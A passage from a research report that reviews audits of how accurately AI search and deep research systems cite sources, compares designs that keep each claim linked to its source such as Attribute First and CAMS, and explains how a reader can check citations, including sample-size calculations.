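| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claims they were cited for.

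Most wrong-source citations would fall in the gap between the last two columns. Assuming that every supporting page is also relevant, this gap is the share of citations that lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. For the commercial models, it ranges from about 19% (Claude Opus 4.5) to about 48% (GPT-5 Mini). It includes citations of trial A's report for trial B's finding, but also citations for details that the model made up. The team didn't separate the two, although it fetched every cited page and so had most of what it needed to look for the failed claims in the other pages.

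Each model was also probably tested on only some of the 130 questions, so small differences between models mean little. The paper gives the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and every share is a multiple of one thirtieth. Several of these shares, including 96.7%, 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. The three open models are especially hard to compare with the others, since they produced a cited report for only 17–40% of questions.

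### Evidence in long PDFs

*CiteVQA*, also from May 2026, has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages. The researchers tested 20 models, which had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer.

The main score is the share of questions on which a model gets both the answer and the evidence right. An LLM judge has to grade the answer at least 4 out of 5, and the evidence has to pass one of two tests:

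- The judge grades the boxed regions at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer.
- The boxes match at least 60% of the crucial evidence. To find this evidence, software hid one element at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer the question. A box matches an element if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 76.0%, while the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5%. Image quality may explain part of that gap, because the open models received shrunken page images. When the researchers halved the number of pixels, Qwen's score fell to 11.8%.

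A model can cite the wrong document only if it has more than one. Only 910 questions (48% of the total) came with multiple documents, and fewer than half of those 910 needed evidence from more than one.

| Documents supplied | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Seed2.0-Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 987 (52.0%) | 76.0% | 61.7% | 51.9% | 25.0% |
| Several, with evidence in one | 487 (25.7%) | 79.7% | 56.9% | 33.5% | 21.6% |
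| Several, with evidence in more than one | 423 (22.3%) | 71.6% | 55.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% |

When all the evidence was in one place, Gemini did slightly better with several documents than with one, while Seed2.0-Pro did far worse. The three groups contain different questions, so this comparison is rough.

The paper also reports that in 35–52% of failures, depending on the model, the answer was right but the model cited a wrong page or an unrelated element, or gave no box. Badly drawn boxes account for 1–5% of failures, and wrong answers account for the rest. If these shares hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave a right answer with wrong or missing evidence on about 8–12% of all questions.

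Many of these errors still credit the right document. In one example, GPT-5.4 correctly gave the hourly rates for the optional years of a contract but cited a different price table in the same contract. Someone who checked the citation would find $145 where the answer has $170. In the multi-document questions, the models had to give a document number with each citation, so the test can reveal citations to the wrong document. But the paper doesn't count them separately, and they presumably fall under "wrong page".

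The answer score is an average grade and the main score is a pass rate, so the gap between them doesn't measure the share of right answers with wrong evidence. For GPT-5.4, the answer score is 87.1 and the main score is 59.0.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, short generated summaries with links, above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that 11.0% of the claims in these overviews, or one in nine, were unsupported. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 7,583 of these produced an overview. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into atomic claims and judged 98,020 of them. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts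 they checked.

The 11.0% leaves out almost all wrong-source citations, because the judge passed a claim if any page the overview cited supported it. Xu and colleagues also recorded links for each overview, not for each sentence, so nobody can tell from those records which link belonged to which sentence.

Even as a measure of unsupported claims, 11.0% is probably too high. The team didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, and about 60% of the claims that seemed to be missing or contradicted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would drop to 5.3%. Weather searches also caused false alarms, because forecast pages change constantly and their numbers often no longer matched the overview by the time the software fetched them.

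In a separate audit of Google's AI Overviews, the AI company Oumi found that about half contained facts that the cited sources didn't support. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Oumi used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI, and a judge model called HallOumi. The answers were correct 85% of the time when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that, over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

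Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for, and that an AI judge can make mistakes. The errors in SimpleQA mainly affect the accuracy figures, but mistakes by the judge could also distort the 56% figure.

The two audits may agree better than one in nine and 56% suggest, because the first figure counts claims and the second counts whole answers. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The average overview has about 13 claims, and a single unsupported one is enough to include it in that 58.1%. This is the better figure to compare with Oumi's 56%, although the searches were different. Published accounts of Oumi's audit describe support from the linked pages in general, so it probably can't reveal wrong-source citations either.

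### News chatbots

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a test run from February 9 to 22, 2026, on six chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. Each chatbot answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, in six languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. Three LLM judges sorted the wrong answers by cause, and all three chose the same cause for 54.5% of them.

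The judges classified 490 wrong answers, or 32.7%, as "source divergence", meaning that the chatbot answered from a related but different source. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

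The 32.7% is the share of wrong answers in which the chatbot answered from a source other than the one the question was about. It isn't a rate of cross-source misattribution, because if the chatbot cites the industry site for the 10%, the citation is correct. These 490 cases make up only 3.9% of all answers.

Some of the errors could involve crediting a claim to the wrong source. For example, one question was how many detainees with links to ISIS had moved from Syria to Iraq, according to spokesperson Saad Maan. A chatbot that takes the number from another report in effect credits Maan with somebody else's figure. Suzgun and colleagues describe quotation errors as one form of source divergence, but they don't count them separately.

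Another category, "entity misbinding", covers facts that the chatbot attached to the wrong person, organization or place, and accounts for 67 wrong answers (4.5%). These errors are closer to blended claims or wrong-source wording, but a chatbot can also make them by confusing two people within a single article.

The audit also included questions with a false detail, sometimes a misattribution. In one, the user asks what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gives 53% but credits the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answers 53% accepts the user's mistake. On 100 questions with false details of various kinds, accuracy ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. The audit has no separate result for misattributions, but the example shows that the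 wrong source can come from the prompt as well as the model.

### Older audits

The 2025 audits mostly tested models that companies have since replaced. Of these audits, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the best design for finding wrong-source errors. It put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems, with results as of August 27, 2025. It uses two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid marks which sources a statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids reveals a wrong-source citation if, for example, a statement cites source 1 but only source 2 supports it.

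The headline measure, citation accuracy, uses only part of this information. It is the share of citations for which the second grid also has a mark:

| System | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31.4% |

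(The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini instead of 50.3%, and its summary range of 40–80% seems to rely on the lower number.)

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues write that the ordinary search modes of Bing, Perplexity and You.com often cite an irrelevant source even when a supporting one exists. They observed this error directly but don't give a number for it. The judge's verdicts on support correlated with human labels at only 0.62, so a count from the grids would need checking by hand.

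Three other 2025 studies are less informative about wrong-source errors. One of them, SourceCheckup, is an automated test of medical answers. It found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from its sources, and that nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. A statement passed if any source in the response supported it, even if it was cited to a different source.

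The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the original article, its publisher and its link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. That figure includes broken and invented links as well as wrong-source errors, in which a tool named the wrong article.

In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%. The 31% includes answers with missing or misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones.

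Some audits assess how credible the sources are. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, with 86% of those rated counting as credible. This figure doesn't measure whether the sources supported Perplexity's claims, and in the AI Overviews data, the credibility of sources had almost no correlation with whether they supported the claims (about 0.05).

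### Why the rates can't be ranked together

The failure rates in these audits, 11% of claims for AI Overviews and 52% of citations for GPT-5.4, don't show which system cites sources more accurately, because only the GPT-5.4 audit would count a citation to the wrong source as a failure.

| Audit | What it counts | What it compares this with | Does a wrong-source citation count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
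| Onweller and colleagues | Claim–citation pairs | The cited page | Yes, together with unsupported claims |
| *CiteVQA* | Questions | Marked evidence in the PDFs | Usually, together with wrong places in the right document |
| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claims | All cited pages together | No |
| Oumi | Whole answers | The linked pages | Probably not |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Answers to questions | The facts in a BBC article | No |
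| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | The cited page, with a record of all the others | Yes, and the grids could separate it |

The choice of unit alone can change a result several-fold. The same data gave 11.0% when counted by claim and 58.1% when counted by overview. Papers can also confuse the units when they cite each other. SourceCheckup's range of 50–90% is the share of whole responses that their sources don't fully support, but Xu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same range as a share of statements. Suzgun and colleagues give 30–50% of statements, which seems to combine SourceCheckup's separate figures for statements and responses.

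The audits also used different tasks. More than half of the searches in the AI Overviews audit were about sports, where a claim might be a score or a kick-off time. Onweller and colleagues used research questions that require many sources. More than half of the DeepTRACE questions are about contested political and social issues.

The audits differ even in what they count as "supported." Xu and colleagues counted claims as supported when the sources backed them only in broader terms, which was true of 4.4% of claims. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation as a failure if the judge was uncertain. Each team also chose its own judge, and that choice alone can change a failure rate several-fold.

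Comparisons within one audit are safer because the questions, the judge and the scoring rule stay the same. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini in the first table is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show which model credits claims to the wrong source more often.

### How many failures are wrong-source errors

None of these audits reports what share of citation errors credit a claim to the wrong source. In the AI Overviews data, at least about 5% of claims weren't supported by any of the cited pages that the team could read, so mix-ups among the cited pages can't explain every error. Some of those claims may have come from pages that Google's system fetched but didn't cite, which would also make them wrong-source errors.

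The DeepTRACE averages allow a rough estimate of how many of GPT-5 deep research's bad citations were wrong-source citations. The system wrote about 142 statements per report with 1.4 citations each, or about 198 citations. Citation accuracy was 79.1%, so about 41 citations were bad. About 124 of the statements were relevant to the question, and no source supported 12.5% of these, which is 15 or 16 statements. If these unsupported statements also had 1.4 citations each, they would account for about 22 of the 41 bad citations. The other 19 or 20, a little under half, would belong to statements that another source in the list supports. This report counts those as wrong-source citations, even when the same claim also has a good citation.

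That estimate depends heavily on how many citations the unsupported statements had. The share of bad citations that point to the wrong source could range from almost 0%, if those statements had nearly three citations each, to 100%, if they had none. A judge that compares each statement with 18 sources will also wrongly mark some statements as supported, which makes the wrong-source share look larger.

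The same calculation with Perplexity deep research's averages gives three or four accurate citations per report but only about 0.2 relevant statements with any support. These figures are consistent only if most of the accurate citations are on statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or if the averages cover different sets of answers.

Evidence from other settings is compatible with wrong-source citations making up a substantial share of errors, but can't confirm it. In *CiteVQA*, right answers with wrong or missing evidence make up 35–52% of failures, but many of those citations point to the right document. In the open-source system AI-Q, wrong-source citations were at most about 22% of the errors that began with the orchestrator, excluding any hallucinations whose wording credited the wrong source.

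These results are consistent with wrong-source errors making up anywhere from a small minority to more than half of failed citations, and the share could easily differ between systems. Someone could narrow that range with the two DeepTRACE grids by counting the bad citations in rows where a different source is marked as supporting the claim, then reading a sample of those sources to confirm that they support it.

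## Writing so that each claim keeps its source

A system can assign a source to each claim before it writes, while it writes, or after it has finished the text. To assign sources beforehand, it can select passages to write from, or split every document into separate claims and write from those. The two multiples in the table come from *Attributable by Construction*, which compared both designs with a model that cites while it writes.

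| Design | What software can guarantee | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | Each marker leads to a supplied document | The model picks the wrong marker or leaves it out | 1 |
| Find citations afterwards | Each citation leads to a supplied document | The search picks a similar document or finds none, and a wrong name in the sentence stays there | A second pass |
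| Select passages, then write from them | Each sentence has the passages that the system chose for it | The model adds details from elsewhere | 2.5 times |
| Extract claims with quotations, then write from them | Each sentence leads to an exact passage | A claim misreads its passage, or the system merges two different claims | 8 times |

### Labels in the prompt

The evidence that labels help a model keep documents apart is indirect. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) gave 20 models a pasted text followed by a user's comment and asked them to edit the text. When nothing marked the boundary, every model put part of the comment into some of its edits. A blank line made no significant difference. Explicit boundary markers significantly reduced the mixing in 19 of the 20 models but didn't eliminate it. In 17 models, mixing was more common when the comment fitted the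 pasted text, so models may also be more likely to mix trial reports written in similar phrases.

*Astute RAG* (2024) labelled each passage as either the model's own memory or an external document, then removed the labels to measure their effect. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the labels raised the accuracy of answers by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. The labels didn't distinguish one external document from another, and the experiment scored answers, not citations, so it provides little evidence about how systems credit claims to the wrong document.

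Labels take little effort to add, though, and a good format avoids some known problems. OpenAI recommends keeping each source's ID the same across runs and, optionally, adding a title, web address and date. For search results, its IDs include the number of the tool call, so the first file from one search is "turn0file0" and the first file from the next is "turn1file0". These IDs would prevent the clash between AI-Q's numbered source lists, as long as the agents don't each start counting tool calls from zero.

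Developers must also choose how much text each label covers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, split documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four open models cite them. They compared chunk sizes only across statements that cited similar amounts of text. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and amount cited, the best chunk size was four to eight sentences. For statements by Llama-3.3-70B that cited four to seven sentences, a combined score for precision and recall was 0.51 with single-sentence chunks and 0.69 with four-sentence chunks. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

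One of their examples shows why citing a single sentence can fail. The model cited the sentence that names Alberic III, but the fact about him was in the sentences that followed. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, however, because a chunk counts towards precision if it contains anything relevant, and a longer chunk is more likely to. The score also covers every kind of bad citation, including those to the wrong place in the right document.

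### What providers' citation features return

The main providers' citation features differ in how much of the source they show. Anthropic's shows the quoted passage, but the model can't quote from a document's title or its optional "context" field. If trial B's name appears only in the title, the quotation will read "the mean effect was 0.60" without naming the trial. A developer can avoid this by supplying the text in custom blocks, which the software doesn't split further, and putting the trial's name in each block. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the feature had higher recall and precision than asking for citations in the prompt.

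Google's search feature and OpenAI's web search return each page's address and title but not the supporting passage, so anyone checking a claim has to open the page and find the passage. In Google's example, the titles are just domain names such as "uefa.com".

Cohere's *RAG Citations* documentation explains how developers can choose when the model cites. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then adds citations. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes, which Cohere says makes the citations slightly less relevant.

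### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On ALCE's questions, citing afterwards scored 42% for citation correctness, compared with 21% for citing while writing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing did better, scoring 94% compared with 75%. The scores on the other two datasets were almost equal. Citation correctness here combines precision and recall, measured against a list of the right citations, so it doesn't isolate wrong-source errors.

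Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses, largely because this gave better "coverage". But it's unclear what coverage measures. They define it almost the same way as recall, and a method with 27% recall could score at most 43% for correctness, yet they report 27% coverage and 94% correctness on FEVER. The methods also differed in how they searched for and checked evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when citations are added.

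Adding citations after an answer is written can't correct wording that credits a claim to the wrong source, even with better searching. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that writes an answer from a few retrieved documents and then identifies which of them support it. This second step reduced the average number of documents listed from 5.00 to 2.31 and left the quality of the answers unchanged, because it can remove sources but can't revise the text.

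### Selecting passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model copies out the passages worth using, and software finds each one in the documents by matching the text.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from its group, and the passages in that group become the citation.

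In this version, the model doesn't write citation markers, so it can't write the wrong one. A similar change to AI-Q, a deep research system, gave its orchestrator extracts instead of notes. But the model can still swap two trials' results when it writes a sentence from passages about both, and it can add details that aren't in the group.

Human annotators compared a faster version, which plans and writes in a single call, with a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. In answers to questions, the passages cited by the faster version fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for whole documents. In summaries, the passages fully supported 79.9%, compared with 89.3% for whole documents. Whole documents have an advantage in this test because they contain far more text that might support a sentence. Of 109 sentences that the passages didn't fully support, about 42% had partial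 support. Their citations identified the right document but too little of it, and the missing details were often in the rest of the same source sentence or in the next one. Checking a summary took 22 seconds with passages and 47 with whole documents.

### Extracting claims with quotations

In June 2026, *Attributable by Construction* introduced CAMS, which builds on this method. Passages from different documents are hard to combine, even when they report the same fact, so CAMS turns each passage into a claim that makes sense on its own and merges claims that mean the same thing.

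Suppose trial A's report contains "the mean effect was 0.10", trial B's contains "the mean effect was 0.60", and a review mentions trial B's result. CAMS would process them as follows:

1. A language model lists the atomic claims in each document. For each one it gives a self-contained version ("Trial B found an effect of 0.60"), an exact quotation ("the mean effect was 0.60") and the document's ID.
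2. Software looks for the quotation in that document and stores its position. The model never supplies positions, because models miscount them. If there is no exact match, the software accepts a passage that is at least 85% similar, and otherwise drops the claim.
3. Software groups claims with similar embeddings. An entailment model then confirms a merge only if each claim establishes the other. The two trials' results look alike but fail this test. Trial B's claim and the review's version pass, so they form one cluster with two sources.
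4. The entailment model looks for contradictions between claims that are similar but unmerged, or that share a name or number. Different results from different trials don't contradict each other, but they could appear to if the claims had lost the trials' names.
5. The system selects clusters that are important, well supported by their own passages, and different from those it has already chosen.
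6. A language model writes the text from the selected claims and ends each sentence with cluster IDs, as in "Trial B found an effect of 0.60 [g2]". Software replaces g2 with the stored passages from trial B's report and the review.
7. Another model checks each sentence against its passages, and the system repairs or drops the sentences that fail.

Steps 2 and 5 carry risks for research summaries. The similarity rule in step 2 is too loose for numbers. By CAMS's measure, "the mean effect was 0.60" and "the mean effect was 0.10" are about 96% similar, so a misquoted figure could still match, and later checks would have to catch it. Step 5 treats a claim as more important when more documents report it, so Trial B's result would look more important because the review repeats it, even though the review adds no new evidence.

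### What the stored link guarantees

CAMS guarantees provenance, the stored link from a statement back to the passage it came from. Every sentence has at least one cluster ID, every ID leads to at least one passage, and the system deletes any sentence whose IDs it can't read. The guarantee holds even if the models perform badly, because ordinary software looks up the links in a table. CAMS's guarantee goes further than Anthropic's, which ensures that each citation is valid but not that every claim has one.

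It doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. *Attributable by Construction* lists five ways in which that can fail, and estimates how often most of them happen:

| Failure | Measured rate | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| E1: The claim misreads its passage | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering | Usually an unsupported claim |
| E2: The self-contained version adds a wrong name, date or place | 12% | Wrong-source wording, if it names the wrong study |
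| E3: The quotation matches a different place in the document | 4% | Right document, wrong place |
| E4: The system merges two different claims | 10% of merged pairs | Wrong-source citation |
| E5: The checking model misjudges whether a passage supports a sentence | No direct figure | Any of the above goes unnoticed |

(For E5, the paper instead measures how well a model detects contradictions. It found 65% of them, and 81% of those it reported were real.)

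A wrong merge is a cross-source misattribution. If CAMS put the two trials' results in one cluster, "One trial found an effect of 0.60" would link to both reports, and the link to trial A's report would be wrong. The two-way entailment check prevents many such merges. According to human annotations, 90% of merged pairs belonged together with the check, compared with 71% without it. The paper says the check slightly lowers recall, but its table shows higher recall with the check (78%) than without it (73%). This is odd because the check can only block merges.

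E2 may be the more serious problem for scientific papers. If the model fills in the wrong trial's name when it rewrites "the mean effect was 0.60", the link will still lead to trial B's report, and the checking model might not detect the error because the quotation doesn't name a trial. Longer quotations, or a check that includes the document's title, would help.

The list also leaves out an error in step 6, where a language model still writes the cluster IDs and could attach g1 to trial B's result, just as other models attach the wrong document number. The final check should catch most of these swaps, since trial A's passage gives a different figure, but no other step would catch them. Attribute First avoids the problem when it writes one sentence at a time, because the software already has a record of which passages it supplied.

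### What the extra steps gain

The strongest result for CAMS concerns claims with several sources. *Attributable by Construction* tested each method on 450 statements from news summaries. Annotators had linked each statement to passages in at least two documents, and the methods had to find those passages.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 75% | 64% |
| CAMS without merging claims | 62% | 31% |
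| Attribute First | 61% | 38% |
| Add the second-best document to every citation | 55% | 57% |

CAMS found more of the supporting sources, and a larger share of its citations were correct. The padding baseline, in the last row, comes close to CAMS on recall but not on precision. Without merging, CAMS did no better than Attribute First, so the merging seems to explain the gain. A passage from the right document also counted as an error if it overlapped too little with what the annotators had marked, so these scores are not rates of wrong-source citation.

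CAMS also did better when sources disagreed. On 245 news stories, it reported 61% of the conflicts between sources, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 18% for a model that cited while writing. It attributed each side to its source with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for Attribute First. This accuracy figure is the paper's closest measure of cross-source misattribution, but it's hard to interpret because a conflict was supposed to count as reported only if both sides had the right source.

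For whole summaries, the paper gives these results:

| Measure | Cite while writing | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |
| Time to produce a summary | 10 s | 28 s | 75 s |

People checked CAMS's claims 3.4 times faster than those of the model that cited while writing. Most of that gain came from citing short passages, which Attribute First also does. The annotators saw only the cited text, so when it didn't fully support a claim, they couldn't tell whether another document did. The 11% of CAMS claims without full support therefore include both claims credited to the wrong source and claims that no source supports. All of them had a working link to a real passage.

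Attributing claims before writing accounted for only part of CAMS's accuracy. A version that used the same claims, clusters and writing model but searched for citations afterwards had a citation precision of 79%, compared with 84% for the full system. The paper calls these results close. Five points isn't negligible, but this version already had 20 of the 25 points that separate CAMS from the model that cited while writing. However, it could not guarantee a citation for every sentence. The search found no good enough citation for 11% of its sentences, and it cited fewer passages for the rest because it tended to choose a single best match.

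CAMS takes 65 seconds longer than citing while writing and saves a person 22 seconds per claim checked, so it saves time overall once someone checks about three claims. It makes little sense for summaries that people only skim. The extra time also grows with the number and length of the documents. The main test set averaged just 2.8 news articles per summary, while a deep research report can draw on dozens of pages. No experiment in the paper used scientific papers. The paper also didn't test a simpler design in which a single model quotes its sources as it writes and software locates the quotations, so its results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the quotations alone.

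## Checking a finished text

Even a system that links every sentence to a stored passage can't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, so somebody still has to compare the finished text with its sources. Careful reading alone isn't enough, since even scientists reading about their own papers overlook faulty references. A reader who has the report and its sources can instead take each cited claim through five steps:

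1. Confirm that the cited source exists, and get a copy.
2. Search the copy for any quotation or number in the claim.
3. Read the passage and decide whether it establishes the claim.
4. If it doesn't, look for the claim in the other sources.
5. Check the names and dates in the sentence against the source that does support the finding.

For example, a text might say "Trial A found an effect of 0.60 [1]", where source 1 is trial A's report. The report exists, but the reader searches it for 0.60 and finds nothing, and the results passage gives 0.10. The reader then searches the other sources and finds 0.60 in trial B's report, so they change the marker to [2] and, at step 5, change "Trial A" to "Trial B".

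Scripts can do most of the searching, but every step can end in a judgment:

| Step | What a script can do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Open links and look up titles in databases | Which real work a faulty reference means |
| 2. Quotations and numbers | Search for exact text and common variants (0.60, 0.6, 60%) | Whether a matching number measures the same thing |
| 3. Cited passage | Display the passage, with a first verdict from an LLM judge | Whether the passage establishes the claim |
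| 4. Other sources | Rank passages from every source by similarity to the claim | Whether the best match supports the claim |
| 5. Names and dates | Compare them with the source's title, authors and year | Whether the source is reporting its own finding or somebody else's |

### Existence and exact matches

A source can be missing from a database and still exist. The test set in *Who Checks the Citations?* includes 132 genuine legal citations that return no results in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, so it's worth trying a second database before calling a reference fabricated. If a reference is partly wrong, the checker also has to identify the intended source. The software in *CiteAnchor* (2026) proposes a correction only when the evidence points to exactly one real work. If several works remain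 plausible, it reports the reference as false and leaves the correction blank, which is also a sensible approach when checking by hand.

Passing step 1 is weak evidence that a citation will pass the later steps. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three AI models made to real works when answering biomedical questions. One LLM judge rated 15.9% of the cited works as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. Neither judge looked for the claim in other papers, so these figures include both claims credited to the wrong source and claims that no source supports.

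Searching for exact words takes little compute and catches errors that language models miss. *Is this Citation on Point?* examined planted errors that GPT-5 had accepted, in which the citation gave the right case but the wrong page. In 92% of the errors involving a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. One sentence quoted a court on why statements "must be analyzed in context" and cited a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a similar sentence, which it attributed to the page. About two-thirds of its explanations for accepting a wrong page described text that wasn't there. Anyone using a model for step 3 should make it copy out the supporting passage and have a script confirm that the passage exists.

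A failed search doesn't prove an error, however. The source may express the number differently, or the text of a scanned page may be faulty. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that check page citations in documents such as scanned letters, forms and tables. With Gemini, their system recognised 90.4% of the correct citations when given an image of the page, but at most 72.6% when given only the extracted text. A successful search can also mislead, because trial A's report might contain 0.60 only where it discusses trial B.

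### Looking in the other sources

*CiteFix* (2025) automates a version of step 4. It compares each cited claim with every document the system retrieved and moves the citation to the closest matches. This can repair a wrong-source citation, but it can't remove a claim that no document supports. On a set of planted errors where only 34.3% of citations were correct, Qian and colleagues found that their version of the method raised the share to 50.3%. Their own system, which can keep a citation, move it or delete the claim, raised it to 87–90%. (All these citations pointed to pages within one document, so the test measures how well software finds the right page, not the right source.)

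Deleting claims too early loses true ones. The system looked for support only within two pages of the cited page, so it deleted claims whose evidence was further away, as it was for about 31% of the planted wrong-page citations. A person should search every source in full before deleting anything.

A better match in another source doesn't prove that the original citation was wrong. For *ATTRICITE* (2026), reviewers examined 100 cited passages from research papers and found a plausible alternative source for 15. That is why reading the cited passage comes before searching the other sources.

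### Which claims to check first

A long report can contain hundreds of cited claims, and few readers will check them all. Numbers are a good place to start, because they are easy to search for and because two swapped findings may differ only in their numbers. Comparisons between studies are the next thing to check, because swapping the results of two trials can reverse the conclusion.

Sentences with several citations are also worth checking early, because a reader who finds one source that supports the sentence may miss another that doesn't, or the sentence may combine details that should be kept separate. It helps to scan the reference list for sources with similar titles, authors or methods and check the claims that cite them. If a link for trial A's finding opens trial B's report, a hurried reader may miss the mistake because the treatment and the kind of study are right.

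Checking the riskiest claims first finds errors quickly, but the error rate among those claims is probably higher than in the whole text. Estimating the overall rate requires a random sample of claims.

### How many claims to check

Suppose that 5% of a report's claims have the wrong source. A claim picked at random then has a 95% chance of being clean, and 60 such claims are all clean with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if a reader checks 60 random claims and finds no errors, a rate of 5% or more is unlikely. Smaller samples are much less informative, and low error rates take far more checks to rule out:

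| True error rate | Chance that 20 checks find nothing | Chance that 60 checks find nothing | Chance that 300 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 36% | 4.6% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean checks. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* clean checks would happen only 5% of the time:

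(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 60 checks find no errors, the upper bound is about 5%, and if 300 find none, it is about 1%. If one of the 60 finds an error, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%.

These formulas assume a very long report and are slightly too cautious for a short one. If 10 of a report's 200 claims have the wrong source, 60 random checks will miss all 10 only 2.6% of the time.

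The bound also assumes that the checker never misses an error. A checker who catches only 80% of errors should divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 5% to about 6%. The bound applies only to the text that the sample came from. Sixty clean checks of one report are weak evidence about the next report from the same system, which may draw on sources that are easier to confuse.

The checker should decide in advance whether to count only wrong-source errors or every failed citation. Both rates are calculated the same way, but they aren't comparable.

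### How well models catch planted errors

Researchers measure how many errors a checker misses by planting errors in real texts and counting how many it finds. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 model configurations on step 3 this way. Its author, Apurv Verma, altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in three ways. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked and the cited page (or the whole case if the citation gave no page), and had to determine whether the citation supported the claim. The table gives the range across the 14 configurations.

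| What the model flagged | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: a case from an unrelated document | 94.8–99.8% | 93.0–100.0% |
| Planted: another case cited in the same document | 73.6–93.0% | Not tested |
| Planted: the right case but the wrong page | 36.5–60.6% | 51.5–82.7% |
| Valid citations, flagged by mistake | 4.1–43.7% | 5.4–52.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on swaps within one document, the closest of the three to a wrong-source citation. It caught 93.0% of them while flagging 7.7% of valid citations in court opinions. Most of its flags could still be false alarms in practice. If 50 of 1,000 citations were swaps of this kind, it would catch about 46 and also flag about 73 valid ones.

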